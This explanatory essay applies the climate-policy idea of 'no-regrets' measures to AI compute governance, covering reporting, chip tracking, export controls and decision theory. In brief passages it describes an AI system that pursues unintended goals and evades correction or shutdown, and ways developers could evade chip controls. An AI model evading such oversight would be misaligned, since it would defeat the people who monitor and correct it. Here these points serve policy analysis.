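# No-Regrets Policy: From Climate Adaptation to AI Compute Governance

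## The question, the measures and the futures they are tested against

In climate policy, a no-regrets measure is one whose benefits at least equal its costs in every plausible future, including one where the climate doesn't change as feared. Repairing leaking water pipes is a standard example. A water company pays to collect, treat and pump its water, so each leaked litre costs it money whether or not droughts get worse. If they do, the saved water is worth more. ClimateXChange's *Examples of ‘no-regret’, ‘low-regret’ and ‘win-win’ adaptation actions*, which summarises a brief for the Scottish Government, gives leak repair as its example for this reason.

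American utilities lose 17% of their treated water to leaks. Amanda Rupiper and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, used data from more than 800 utilities to model how far each could reduce its losses before further repairs cost more than they saved. The median utility could cut its losses by 34.7%, at a median cost of $277 per acre-foot (about 1,230 cubic metres). According to UC ANR's *Leaks an untapped opportunity for water savings*, that is cheaper than most of the usual ways to save water, including conservation campaigns and rebates.

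In the same study, cutting losses by a third pays for the median utility, but requiring every utility to stop every leak would not. Rupiper and colleagues found that even a moderate uniform standard is too strict for some utilities and too lax for others. Whether leak repair is a no-regrets measure therefore depends on how much repair a government requires, and from which utilities. Where it does pay, somebody usually wants it for reasons other than climate adaptation. Climate-ADAPT's *Private investment in a leakage monitoring program to cope with water scarcity* records that Lisbon's leak-monitoring programme went ahead mainly to serve other policy goals, although its planners did consider the climate.

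Writers on AI policy have begun to use the phrase "no-regrets" for rules about the chips that run advanced AI. The hazard is that people lose control of very capable AI systems, or that someone uses them to do great harm. Nobody knows whether either will happen. The question is whether any rule about AI chips would be worth its cost even if neither does.

### Compute, and why governments can control it

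Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. During training, a model learns from a very large body of data. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program. Engineers measure compute in operations, each a single addition or multiplication.

Most of this work happens on specialised chips in data centres. The American company Nvidia designs about half of the AI chips sold, and its chips supply more than 66% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by the research group Epoch AI. Nvidia's H100 chip cost about $34,000 at its release in 2022. An AI chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, as much as a microwave oven, and the most advanced AI projects each need tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

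A model also needs data, algorithms and skilled people, so a government could in principle try to regulate any of these. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is easier to govern than the others because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable and comes from very few suppliers. They rated compute high on all four properties, and algorithms low on detectability and excludability.

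Large AI clusters are detectable because of the size of the equipment. A cluster of 20,000 H100s consumes more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Epoch AI tracks the construction of such sites through satellite images and permits in its database *AI data centers*, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check on what permits and company publications disclose. But an owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial building, and satellite images do not show which models a data centre runs. To learn that, a government needs the owner's cooperation.

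A chip is excludable because whoever holds it can disconnect everyone else, and because a chip busy with one job cannot do another at the same time. A published algorithm is not excludable, because anyone can copy it at almost no cost and the copies remain if the author withdraws the original. Sastry and colleagues note that the United States government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

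Quantifiability is the simplest of the four. An inspector can count chips and look up the speed and memory of each type. There is no comparable way to measure talent, and the usual proxies, such as a researcher's citation count, are poor.

TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all leading AI chips. It relies on lithography machines made only by ASML in the Netherlands, and on high-bandwidth memory that comes mostly from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

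These properties give governments more leverage over training than over what follows it. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can run on a single cluster of a few chips. The trained model is also a file that people can copy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls compute a strong point of control but acknowledges that developers may one day use other types of computing hardware.

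### Alignment

Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people want and keep doing so as they become more capable, which is close to the definition in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). Researchers disagree about how difficult this will be for systems much more capable than today's. Ordinary engineering and testing will be enough if it is easy. If it is hard, the result could be "loss of control", where a developer builds a highly capable system that works towards something its makers never intended, and fails to notice until people can no longer correct it or switch it off.

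Alignment research lacks good feedback, which is one reason to expect difficulty. Someone who wants to make a model better at a task can train it, score it on a benchmark, adjust the training and try again. An alignment researcher needs to know whether the model will misbehave after release, and no test before release measures that directly. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes what researchers do instead. They observe behaviour in staged situations, look for signals inside the model, attack it or try their techniques on weaker models. They must then judge how far the results carry over to the released model.

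A system's specific actions are also hard to predict when it is more capable than its overseers. Someone watching the chess computer Deep Blue can be confident that it will win without being able to predict its moves, since anyone who could predict them would play as well as it does. *The AI Risk Spectrum* predicts that this kind of uncertainty will grow with capability.

Neither argument proves that alignment is hard. The substitute tests may be good enough, and overseers do not need to foresee every move of a system that shares their aims. AI developers have not settled the question either. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), written by the chief science officer of Anthropic, a leading AI company, cites "our uncertainties about alignment" as a reason not to let AI systems improve themselves without human oversight.

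### Three measures

Compute reporting is a duty to tell a government about large training runs or large computing clusters.

Chip tracking means keeping a record of who holds advanced AI chips and where. The record can be a registry that tracks each numbered chip from factory to destruction, much as nuclear inspectors account for fissile material, or it can draw on checks inside the chip that confirm its location. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) covers both.

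Export controls are legal limits on selling AI chips, or the machines that make them, to certain countries or buyers. The United States has applied them broadly to advanced AI chips bound for China since October 2022.

Reporting and tracking give a government information, while export controls keep some buyers from getting chips. The measures can also support one another. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, inspectors would use records of chip purchases to check that owners had reported all their compute.

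### Four futures

A rule about chips is not necessarily wasted if alignment is easy or valuable if it is hard. The rule therefore can't be judged only by dividing the possible futures into those two cases, even though that is the obvious way to divide them.

If alignment is easy, AI systems will reliably do what their operators want, even when the operator is a criminal or a hostile army. Solving alignment would remove the danger that people lose control of their machines, but people could still use them deliberately to do harm. A measure that turns out to be unnecessary against loss of control may therefore still be worthwhile, for example because it helps to catch a group training a model for cyberattacks or denies chips to an aggressive state. It may also do damage if the state that loses the chips responds by racing harder. Testing measures against a single "easy" future would miss these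 benefits and harms.

The future in which alignment is hard also has to be split in two, according to whether dangerous systems still require a great many chips. The danger is real in both cases, but a government can contain it by regulating chips only if they do. If they don't, a rule about chips could impose a large burden without protecting anyone.

That makes four futures.

In the **mild future**, alignment is easy, and police forces, security teams and diplomats can manage misuse and rivalry between states. The equivalent in climate adaptation is a future in which the climate never changes. Here, a measure's co-benefits alone must cover its full cost. Co-benefits are benefits unrelated to the hazard, such as better information for planning the electricity supply.

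In the **misuse-and-rivalry future**, alignment is easy, but criminals, terrorists or competing governments use obedient AI systems in dangerous ways. The United States and China matter most because they are the main developers of AI and the dominant powers. Barnett notes that a war between them could increase the pressure on each to build more advanced systems.

In the **future where alignment is hard and compute is scarce**, a developer needs a very large stock of chips to build a dangerous system. A government that knows where the chips are can then slow or stop development. Barnett sets out what a full regime would require: a ban on training runs above a set number of operations, moving all sizeable clusters into monitored data centres, close tracking of new chips, limits on research that would undermine the ban, and mutual inspection between rival states. Compute reporting, chip tracking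 and export controls fall far short of such a regime, but each could form part of it.

**The hard-alignment future where compute no longer constrains developers.** In this future, alignment is hard, and algorithms have become so efficient that a dangerous system needs too few chips for chip controls to achieve much. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a model takes 10,000 chips to train today, one chip of the same kind could train an equally capable model in the same time after about eight and a half years at the slowest of these rates, or a little over two years at the fastest. Developers could also evade the controls by spreading one training run over many clusters, each too small for the authorities to monitor.

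The evidence from 2026 does not clearly favour either of the hard-alignment futures as a guide to how much compute will matter. In December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He also said that much of the recent gain in ability came from better algorithms, as the Chinese outlet IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). This could mean that compute is becoming less important, but Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Some of that money presumably pays for serving customers, so the total does not show how many chips the research needs.

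The two findings are compatible, because the final training run is only part of what a developer computes. Better algorithms come from experiments, and experiments need chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

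If AI systems multiplied the labour tenfold while the compute stayed fixed, progress would speed up only about three and a half times. Tadepalli concludes that the case for regulating research compute is stronger than it looks. But the same formula lets labour replace chips without limit, so a laboratory with half the compute could keep its old pace with about 1.8 times the labour. If AI supplies that labour, it needs chips to run on, and how many it needs may determine whether compute stays scarce.

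The world could also move from scarce to abundant compute while governments deliberate. Barnett expects chips to spread and algorithms to improve unless somebody intervenes, and sees no clear sign of when control becomes impossible. A measure that would work in 2027 might therefore be useless some years later, even if alignment is still just as hard.

Four futures are still a simplification. Alignment may be hard for some kinds of system and easy for others, and criminals and rival states would still be threats if alignment were hard. Chip scarcity also matters in the misuse-and-rivalry future, since a government cannot stop an enemy from building a weapon that requires only a few chips. The four futures have no probabilities attached, because a no-regrets measure has to be worth taking in every one of them, however unlikely.

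## How climate policy came to speak of no-regrets and low-regrets

Climate negotiators were already using "no regrets" around 1990, but they applied it to cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, not to leak repair or flood defences. On 30 January 1989 James Baker, the new American Secretary of State, addressed a gathering in Washington of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments. Washington Monthly quotes him as warning that they could "probably not afford to wait until all the uncertainties have been resolved". According to *Jan 30, 1989*, a post on the climate-history blog All Our Yesterdays, he proposed starting with things that governments had other reasons to do.

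This soon became a negotiating position. In the talks that led to the 1992 climate treaty, European governments wanted binding targets and timetables for carbon dioxide, modeled on the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals. The United States refused, largely because of the projected cost to its economy. It proposed instead that governments choose policies useful in their own right, count every greenhouse gas, not just carbon dioxide, and keep their commitments voluntary, as *Framework Agreement on Climate Change* recounts. C. Boyden Gray, President George H. W. Bush's White House counsel, co-wrote *A "No Regrets" Environmental Policy* (Gray and Rivkin, 1991), which explained the administration's proposals in the magazine *Foreign Policy*.

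The American position treated "no regrets" as the limit of climate policy. A policy worth its cost only because of climate change did not qualify, however likely climate change was. The idea itself does not require this limit. A government can adopt every measure that pays for itself and then consider others that are worth their cost only if the climate changes.

### Emission cuts that pay for themselves

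The IPCC covered the debate about no-regrets policies in two chapters of its Second Assessment (1996) and included a formal definition in its Third Assessment (2001). The glossary of the Third Assessment's *Working Group III* volume, which deals with cutting emissions, describes a no-regrets policy as one that would "generate net social benefits whether or not there is climate change". The benefits, which may include lower energy bills and cleaner local air, must together at least equal the policy's cost to society, not counting the value of avoiding climate change. Vanuatu's national advisory board on climate change (NAB) uses almost the same definition and informally calls such options "measures worth doing anyway".

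Suppose a programme to insulate houses costs $100 million, saves $90 million in fuel and prevents $20 million worth of illness by reducing smoke. Society gains $10 million even if the climate never changes, so this is a no-regrets policy. If the programme saved only $70 million in fuel, society would lose $10 million before counting the avoided warming. It would no longer be a no-regrets policy, but it might still be a good one, because the avoided warming could be worth far more than $10 million.

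Even the profitable version of the programme may not happen by itself, because homeowners would pay $100 million and get back $90 million, while much of the benefit of cleaner air would go to their neighbours. The IPCC calls this kind of shortfall "no regrets potential", the gap between the emission cuts that people will make at the prices they face and the cuts that would be worth making at society's costs.

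The IPCC's *No Regrets Options*, a section of the same volume, describes leaving out avoided climate damage as a convention. The convention suits emission cuts well because analysts do not have to predict how much damage climate change will do. It is also cautious, because if warming turns out to be harmful, a cut that already paid for itself becomes worth even more. It is therefore enough to test a cut against a future in which the climate stays as it is.

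### Why nobody had taken the gain already

Many economists doubted that such policies were common. They reasoned that if insulation saves more than it costs, somebody should already have installed it. The IPCC summarised the dispute in a diagram with economic activity on one axis and emission reductions on the other. A curve, the production frontier, marks the largest emission cut possible at each level of output. An economy on the curve already uses its resources as well as it can, so it must give up some output for each further cut. An economy below the curve wastes some of its resources, so it can cut emissions without losing output, or even while increasing it, until it reaches the frontier.

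Free gains therefore exist only if the economy starts below its frontier, and analysts disagreed about whether it does. "Bottom-up" studies examined how particular industries, especially energy, produced things. They mostly assumed that firms were not using the best available methods, and some found that cutting emissions would save money overall. "Top-down" models assumed that the economy was already efficient, so every cut in them had a positive cost. Neither group could settle the matter by measuring the frontier, because its position changes with technology and the distribution of resources, and drawing it requires a judgement about how much different goods are worth.

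The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) noted that many studies of projects and sectors had found emission cuts with a negative cost. According to the summary that GreenFacts reproduces, these cuts could together save around 6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, or about 14% of the 43 billion tonnes the world emitted in 2000. But the 6-billion-tonne estimate comes from bottom-up studies, and a model that assumed an efficient economy would have produced an estimate of zero.

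The IPCC concluded from the dispute that a no-regrets gain requires a failure in markets or institutions, a policy that can correct the failure for less than the gain is worth, and a government that decides to adopt it. The failure might be missing information, distorted prices, weak competition, unclear property rights or a lack of credit. It might also lie in the tax system, where a government can tax emissions and use the revenue to reduce other taxes that do more harm to the economy. The IPCC lists this "double dividend" as one source of no-regrets gains.

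Anyone who calls a measure no-regrets should therefore be able to name the failure that has kept people from adopting it. For example, repairing leaks would save the median American water utility money. Its managers may not have done so because they do not know where the leaks are, or because they can pass the cost of lost water on to customers. The remedy depends on the reason, since better monitoring would solve the first problem but not the second. Similarly, if a registry of AI chips would pay for itself, its supporters need to explain why chipmakers and their customers have not set one up.

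The IPCC also admitted that most studies had not counted all the external and implementation costs of the policies they assessed. Implementation costs include the inspectors, training and publicity that a programme needs, and leaving them out always makes a policy look cheaper than it is. External effects can be good or bad, and the IPCC pointed out in the summary of the same chapter that counting them can make emission cuts look cheaper or more expensive. Estimates of free gains from this period could therefore be too low or too high, but the missing implementation costs are a reason to expect that many were too high.

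In a single sentence, the IPCC also suggested that a broader definition might require a no-regrets policy not to rule out even better outcomes later, and noted that researchers on emission cuts had not taken this up. For example, a new gas boiler may reduce a household's bills and emissions this year but make the household unwilling to buy a heat pump for another fifteen years. This problem, in which a choice made now closes off better choices later, is called lock-in. It became much more important when people began applying the term "no-regrets" to adaptation.

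### The move to adaptation

In the early 2000s, writers of guidance on adapting to climate change took over the phrase, but they could not carry over its convenient single test. Severe warming can make an adaptation measure less valuable, though it never does this to an emission cut. An irrigation canal, for example, loses its value if the river that feeds it dries up. Dams present the same difficulty. Climate models project large changes in rainfall but disagree even about whether it will rise or fall, as Nassopoulos, Dumas and Hallegatte (2012) note in *Adaptation to an uncertain climate change*. They found that reservoirs are not always a cost-efficient way to adapt, and recommended considering water conservation and unconventional sources of water as well.

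An adaptation measure that is worthwhile in today's climate therefore also has to be worthwhile in future climates. *Climate adaptation*, the 2003 guidance from the UK Climate Impacts Programme (UKCIP), which advised British organisations on adaptation, defines a no-regret option as one that would perform well in the present climate "and under all future climate scenarios". It recommends looking for such options at the outset and avoiding decisions that limit later ones. Rules about AI chips are more like adaptation than emission cuts in this respect, since a rule that helps in one future may do harm in another.

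UKCIP's *Identifying adaptation options* (2007) separates no-regrets from low-regrets measures. A no-regrets measure is worthwhile "whatever the extent of future climate change". Examples include repairing leaks, designing buildings to stay cool in summer, fitting flood-resistant floors and placing electrical controls higher up the wall. A low-regrets measure costs relatively little and may bring large benefits, but mainly if the climate changes. For example, a new housing development could include extra drainage capacity, but most of it may never be needed if rainfall stays the same.

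The line between the two is less clear than the definitions suggest. UKCIP classes avoiding flood plains when choosing a site as no-regrets, but restricting development in flood-prone areas as low-regrets, though both serve the same purpose. This is probably because a developer who chooses to avoid a flood plain can pick another site, whereas a general legal restriction also affects landowners who have no other site to build on.

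#### Hallegatte's five strategies

No-regrets measures cannot solve the whole problem, because some decisions have to anticipate the future climate. The French economist Stéphane Hallegatte explained why in his 2010 slides, *Adaptation, Uncertainty, and Climate Change*. Water systems can last 200 years and buildings for centuries, so their designers need to know what the climate will be. But climate models disagree about Paris. One model gives Paris in 2070 the climate that Córdoba, in southern Spain, has today, while another gives it the much milder climate of Bordeaux. An architect can design a building for either climate without much trouble, but designing one that copes with both is harder.

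Hallegatte then imagined that Paris had to choose a strategy in 2010 and would not learn which model was right until 2025.

| What Paris prepares for | If the climate becomes like Bordeaux's | If the climate becomes like Córdoba's |
|---|---|---|
| Bordeaux: air conditioning for vulnerable people | Small impacts in 2050 | Large impacts in 2050, with air conditioning everywhere, higher energy costs and expensive refitting of buildings |
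| Córdoba: new city planning, refitted buildings, stricter building standards | Very small impacts in 2050, but wasted investment between 2010 and 2025 | Limited impacts in 2050 |

Either strategy could lead to regret. Preparing for Bordeaux is cheap but leaves the city poorly prepared if its summers become like Córdoba's. Preparing for Córdoba costs money that the city cannot recover if they do not. Elsewhere the slides list better building standards as a no-regret measure, but here they are part of the preparation for Córdoba, which wastes money if the climate is milder. Presumably a modest tightening of the standards would pay for itself whatever the climate, but a drastic one would not.

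*Strategies to adapt to an uncertain climate change* (Hallegatte, 2008) describes five strategies, and no-regret measures are only one of them. Planners can also prefer reversible choices. A city that forbids building on a piece of land can lift the ban later, but it can hardly demolish a finished suburb. Planners can add safety margins where these are cheap, as with drains in Copenhagen. They can choose "soft" measures such as early warnings, evacuation plans and insurance over sea walls and dikes. Or they can build for a shorter lifetime, for example in places prone to hurricanes, so that the next buildings can be designed with better forecasts.

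Not all of these strategies promise a gain if the climate stays the same. A safety margin costs the city money, and a house built to last thirty years may be worth less than one built to last a hundred. A measure may also fit more than one strategy. An early-warning system, for example, is a soft strategy that may also pay for itself in today's storms. Hallegatte, Shah and colleagues concluded in a later World Bank working paper, *Investment Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty*, that no single decision method suits every project.

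Hallegatte also ran into the economists' old question of why no-regret measures go unused. In Mumbai, adaptation could reduce the direct losses from a once-in-a-century flood to below their present level, and many of the ways to do it were no-regret measures that the city had neglected. The slides suggest this may be because capital markets work poorly, the poor people most at risk have little political weight, or responsibility is split among too many institutions. About half of Mumbai's 18 million people lived in slums, and the slides also raise the question of how a government can act at all where residents have no legal claim to their land. If reasons like these explain the neglect, calling the measures no-regret does not make them easy to carry out. Somebody first has to deal with land rights, credit or the division of powers, and the cost of doing so should be counted against the gain.

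### Two meanings of "low-regrets"

The IPCC changed its vocabulary in a special report on extreme weather and disasters. The report's *Summary for Policymakers* (Allen, Barros and colleagues, 2012) used "low-regrets" for measures that bring benefits in the current climate and in a range of future ones, and recommended them as starting points. Its examples include early-warning systems, land-use planning, sanitation, better drainage, building codes and health surveillance.

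Nairobi shows why such measures appealed to them. Poor people have built weak houses beside the city's rivers, and these growing settlements have blocked natural drainage. Scientists have little ability to project local flash floods, so the city cannot design its defences around a forecast. But stronger building rules, city-wide drains and sewers, and programmes to reduce poverty would help across a range of possible flood trends, and residents would benefit from working sewers within the year they got them.

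The 2012 definition requires benefits but does not mention costs. Taken literally, it would cover any measure that did some good in each climate, however expensive. The *WGII AR5 Glossary* (2013), from the IPCC's Fifth Assessment, fixed this by requiring a low-regrets policy to produce *net* social or economic benefits under the current climate and a range of future scenarios.

The 2013 definition of "low-regrets" is nearly the same as the IPCC's old definition of "no regrets". Both require the gains to at least match the costs without relying on climate change to make up the difference. The main change is that the 2013 definition refers to "a range" of scenarios, which need not include all of them. A drainage system that is worth its cost in the present climate and under moderate warming, but is useless in an extreme case, could be low-regrets by the 2013 definition but would fail UKCIP's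 stricter test for a no-regret option. The IPCC's Sixth Assessment (2022) continued to use both terms when discussing adaptation.

Practitioners often use "low-regret" in a different sense. *Degrees of Change*, a report on what warming could mean for Canada, defines a low-regret option as one whose costs are small or negligible, so that little is lost if it proves unnecessary. The report was published by the National Round Table on the Environment and the Economy (NRTEE), a federal advisory body. Coastal Wiki's *No-regret measures* likewise describes low-regret measures as cheap compared with their possible benefits, and states that they need not be worthwhile in every plausible future.

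| Source | Term | What the measure must do |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC, 2001 | No regrets | Bring net social benefits with or without climate change, not counting avoided climate damage |
| UKCIP, 2003 | No regret | Perform well in the present climate and in all future scenarios |
| UKCIP, 2007 | Low-regrets | Cost relatively little, for possibly large benefits that come mainly if the climate changes |
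| IPCC, 2013 | Low regrets | Bring net benefits in the present climate and in a range of future scenarios |
| *Degrees of Change* | Low-regret | Cost so little that wasting the money would not matter much |

A measure can meet one of these definitions but not the other. Extra ventilation capacity in a new building is low-regret in the Canadian sense because it costs little, but it may fail the IPCC's test because it might bring no benefit in today's climate. A national sanitation programme can easily pass the IPCC's test and still cost billions, which would be a serious loss if the programme somehow proved a mistake.

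The difference makes it easy to mislead readers, even by accident. Someone who recommends a measure because it is cheap, and cites the IPCC for the term, implies that it brings a gain in every future. But the measure may lose money if the hazard never appears. It can still be a sensible purchase, as fire insurance is for the owner of a house that never burns down, but the buyer has to justify it by believing that the hazard is likely enough, or bad enough, to be worth the payment.

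### Objections to the concept

#### The costs fall on particular people

A measure can bring a net benefit to society and still leave some people worse off. Hallegatte's slides give the example of stricter building standards in Paris, which would reduce energy use and protect residents during heat waves, but would also raise construction costs and rents, making it harder for households of modest means to find housing. More parks would cool the city and absorb heavy rain, but they would take up land and so affect prices in a similar way. UKCIP's 2007 guidance acknowledges that many adaptation measures bring gains or losses depending on whose point of view is considered.

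The usual reply, that a net gain leaves enough to compensate the losers, is true, but the definition only requires that compensation be possible. A government could apply the IPCC's test correctly, adopt the standards and never pay the tenants anything. France tried to address the problem in the planning process for its national adaptation strategy, which Hallegatte describes. Participants were to assess measures by their effects on health, biodiversity, quality of life and the distribution of gains and losses, as well as by their cost and urgency. This shows who would lose, but it does not settle how much their losses should count against a gain to everyone else, and the losers may reasonably object to the name "no-regrets".

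#### Measures for today's climate may not prepare anyone for tomorrow's

Dikes are the standard example. They protect people from floods immediately, but Allen and colleagues warn that they also encourage people to settle behind them, which may increase the risk in the long run. Rebuilding quickly after a disaster can have the same effect, by putting houses back where the last ones stood. *Degrees of Change* argues similarly that once a government has built a sea wall, it has little reason to discourage development along the seafront. Ranger and Garbett-Shiels add that planners who ignore climate change now may lock in damage that later generations can undo only at great expense, if at all.

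A strict definition already excludes many of these cases. If the analyst counts the houses that people will build behind the dike and the damage when water eventually overtops it, the dike's benefits may no longer exceed its costs in every future. Coastal Wiki's definition also requires that a no-regret measure avoid lock-in. The objection is therefore mainly to how analysts apply the definition. An analyst who compares costs and benefits only over the next few years, or who treats the number of houses as fixed, will approve dikes that fail the full definition.

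Defenders also reply that present and future needs often coincide. UKCIP recommends starting with the risks of today's weather, partly because past floods and droughts show where people are vulnerable. *Adaptation in the UK*, from the Centre for Climate Change Economics and Policy (CCCEP), reports that plans which hold up under many future climates also reduce present vulnerability in "many cases". But this finding concerns plans designed for an uncertain future, so it does not show that plans designed for the present will also suit the future. A planner who accepts this would first look for measures that work across a range of climates, and then ask which of them already bring benefits.

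#### The label favours easy measures over necessary ones

A government that wants to avoid expensive decisions can announce a list of no-regrets measures and do nothing more. The American position in the treaty talks gives this objection some support. According to All Our Yesterdays, the Bush administration threatened to stay away from the 1992 summit in Rio de Janeiro if the treaty contained targets and timetables for rich countries. It was ready to support policies worth adopting for other reasons, but it refused binding cuts justified by the climate itself.

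Supporters of no-regrets measures usually recommend other measures as well. UKCIP considers no-regrets measures particularly suitable for the near term, because their benefits are obvious and carrying them out gives people experience for harder decisions. Fankhauser and Soare (2015) recommend that European governments fast-track measures with an immediate return, such as using water more efficiently. But they give equal priority to strategic decisions about infrastructure and planning that will affect Europe's vulnerability for a long time. These decisions are urgent because delay would lock in the wrong choice, whether or not they would bring a net benefit in an unchanged climate. This approach works as long as a government does both, but starting with the easy measures is a mistake if money or political attention runs out before the government makes the strategic decisions.

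The label can also discourage people from checking whether a measure deserves it. *Adaptation to water related climate change in cities* (Barraqué and Tassin, 2015), a review of how cities adapt their water systems, describes most of the available solutions as "no-regret". It also reports that cost studies often mention uncertainties but rarely assess them or include them in the final estimates. This weakens the case for the label, because a study that estimates costs for one expected climate cannot show that a measure is worth its cost in all the others.

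## The test stated exactly, and how insurance differs from it

To find out whether a measure deserves the name "no-regrets", an analyst has to estimate its value in each future separately. Let v(a, s) be the net benefit of measure a in future s: everything society gains from the measure minus everything it loses, in money, compared with having no such policy. The measure is no-regrets if

v(a, s) ≥ 0 in every plausible future s.

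A measure that loses money in even one unlikely future fails the test, however much it gains in the others. For a measure already in force, such as the American export controls, "no such policy" means that the government lifts it.

A measure that passes the test is hard to argue against. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) gives the standard definition of weak dominance: one action weakly dominates another if it does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. A no-regrets measure that brings a gain in at least one future therefore weakly dominates doing nothing, and decision theorists agree that nobody should choose a dominated action. People who disagree about how likely AI is to escape human control could all support such a measure. Anyone who opposed it would have to dispute the estimates or propose something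 better.

Cheap insurance has a slightly negative v in the mild future, where the loss is its premium, and a positive v in futures where the hazard is real. The table gives invented values in billions of dollars and, for simplicity, combines all the futures with a real hazard into one.

| Measure | Mild future | Hazard future |
|---|---|---|
| No-regrets measure | +1 | +4 |
| Cheap insurance | −2 | +8 |
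| Measure that backfires | +1 | −4 |

Anyone who checked only the mild future would mistake the measure in the last row for a no-regrets measure.

### When the IPCC's shortcut works

The IPCC took this shortcut with emission cuts when it left out avoided climate damage. To see when it is safe, split the value of a measure into two parts:

v(a, s) = n(a, s) + h(a, s)

Here n is the net benefit apart from the hazard (co-benefits minus costs), and h is the hazard damage the measure prevents. If the measure adds to the damage, h is negative. In the mild future, h is zero, so v equals n, and the shortcut amounts to checking that n is at least zero there.

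The shortcut is sure to agree with the full test only if the measure cannot make the hazard worse and its other benefits hold up in the other futures. Insulation comes close to meeting both conditions. It does not worsen global warming, so h is never negative. Milder winters would reduce the fuel savings, but in the earlier example the savings would have to fall by more than $10 million before the programme lost money. An irrigation canal whose river may dry up fails the second condition.

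A policy aimed at a rival can violate the condition on h. Suppose a government restricts what a rival state can buy, and the restriction gives its own economy a net benefit of $1 billion. The restriction passes the shortcut. But the rival may respond by speeding up its own programme and taking more risks. If that adds $5 billion of damage in the hazard future, the restriction is worth minus $4 billion there. Insulating a house provokes no such response. Whether China responds to chip controls in this way is one of the main disputes about them.

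People can also react to climate adaptation. Ho Chi Minh City used the best forecasts it had to plan about 172 km of dikes and river barriers and 6,000 km of canals and pipes. Hallegatte and colleagues report that rain and tides then exceeded the forecasts, and that people built where planners had not expected them to, perhaps because the defences made them feel safe. The city's flood committee worried that the defences might make flooding worse in some areas. This effect has not been measured, but the concern shows how a protective measure could have a negative h.

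Formal methods often leave out such reactions. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) assumes that a planner's decision does not alter the possible futures, but acknowledges that real decisions sometimes do. A planner can avoid this problem by defining the futures by facts that the measure cannot change, such as how hard alignment is, and counting the rival's reaction as part of v. If nobody knows how the rival will react, nobody knows whether v is positive or negative. This sign uncertainty weakens the case for insurance more than doubt about the size of the benefit does.

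### The break-even probability

Suppose a measure costs $2 billion in every future and prevents $10 billion of damage if the hazard is real. (These numbers are invented, like all those in the rest of this calculation.) It loses $2 billion in the mild future and gains $8 billion, net, in the hazard future. If p is the probability of the hazard, the expected gain in billions is

10p − 2,

which is zero when p is 20%. In general, the break-even probability is the cost divided by the damage prevented.

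Buyers only need to decide whether p is above or below 20%, not estimate it exactly. Someone who puts the hazard at 30% and someone who puts it at 90% should both buy, and someone who puts it at 5% should not.

However, the measure may do nothing even if the hazard is real. In the hard-alignment future where compute no longer constrains developers, a rule about chips could cost $2 billion and prevent no damage. If a real hazard is equally likely to take this form or one the rule can contain, the expected benefit falls from $10 billion to $5 billion, and the break-even probability rises to 40%.

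Now suppose instead that the measure may backfire. In the hazard future there is a chance q that it does $15 billion of harm instead of preventing $10 billion. The expected benefit there, before subtracting the cost, is 10(1 − q) − 15q, or 10 − 25q. The break-even probability becomes

p* = 2 / (10 − 25q).

| Chance of backfire in the hazard future | Expected benefit there, before cost | Break-even probability of the hazard |
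|---|---|---|
| 0% | $10 billion | 20% |
| 10% | $7.5 billion | 27% |
| 20% | $5 billion | 40% |
| 30% | $2.5 billion | 80% |
| 32% | $2 billion | 100% |
| 40% | $0 | None |

With a 30% chance of backfire, the measure is worth buying only for someone at least 80% sure of the hazard. Above 32%, it is not worth buying even if the hazard is certain. At 40%, the expected good and harm cancel out, so the government would pay $2 billion for no net benefit on average.

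Making the measure cheaper helps only up to a point. If it cost $100 million instead of $2 billion, the break-even probability with a 30% chance of backfire would be 4%. But above a 40% chance of backfire, the measure does more harm than good in the hazard future, whatever it costs. Someone who recommends a measure because it costs little therefore also has to show that it would do more good than harm in that future.

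These sums treat a dollar as equally valuable in every future, but most people do not. As Hallegatte and colleagues explain, only a risk-neutral society would be indifferent between a certain loss of $1 and a 10% chance of losing $10. A household that buys fire insurance usually pays more than its expected loss, because it could not easily bear the loss from a fire. A cautious government might likewise buy protection when the probability of the hazard is below 20%. But if the measure might backfire, caution is also a reason to refuse it, because the extra harm would come in the future where society is already worst off.

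### Minimax regret

"Regret" has a different technical meaning in decision theory, which goes back to a 1951 paper by the American statistician Leonard Savage. The regret of an action in a given future is the gap between its value and that of the best available action:

r(a, s) = max over d of v(d, s) − v(a, s)

The minimax regret rule is to find each action's largest regret in any future and choose the action for which this is smallest.

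Suppose measure A yields a gain of 1 in every future and measure B yields a gain of 5. A passes the no-regrets test because it always beats having no policy. But a government that chose A over B would have a regret of 4 in Savage's sense whatever happened. An action has zero regret everywhere only if it is the best action in every future, which is a much harder test to pass. The difference matters when a government has the staff or political support for only one measure, but if it can adopt both, A is still worth having.

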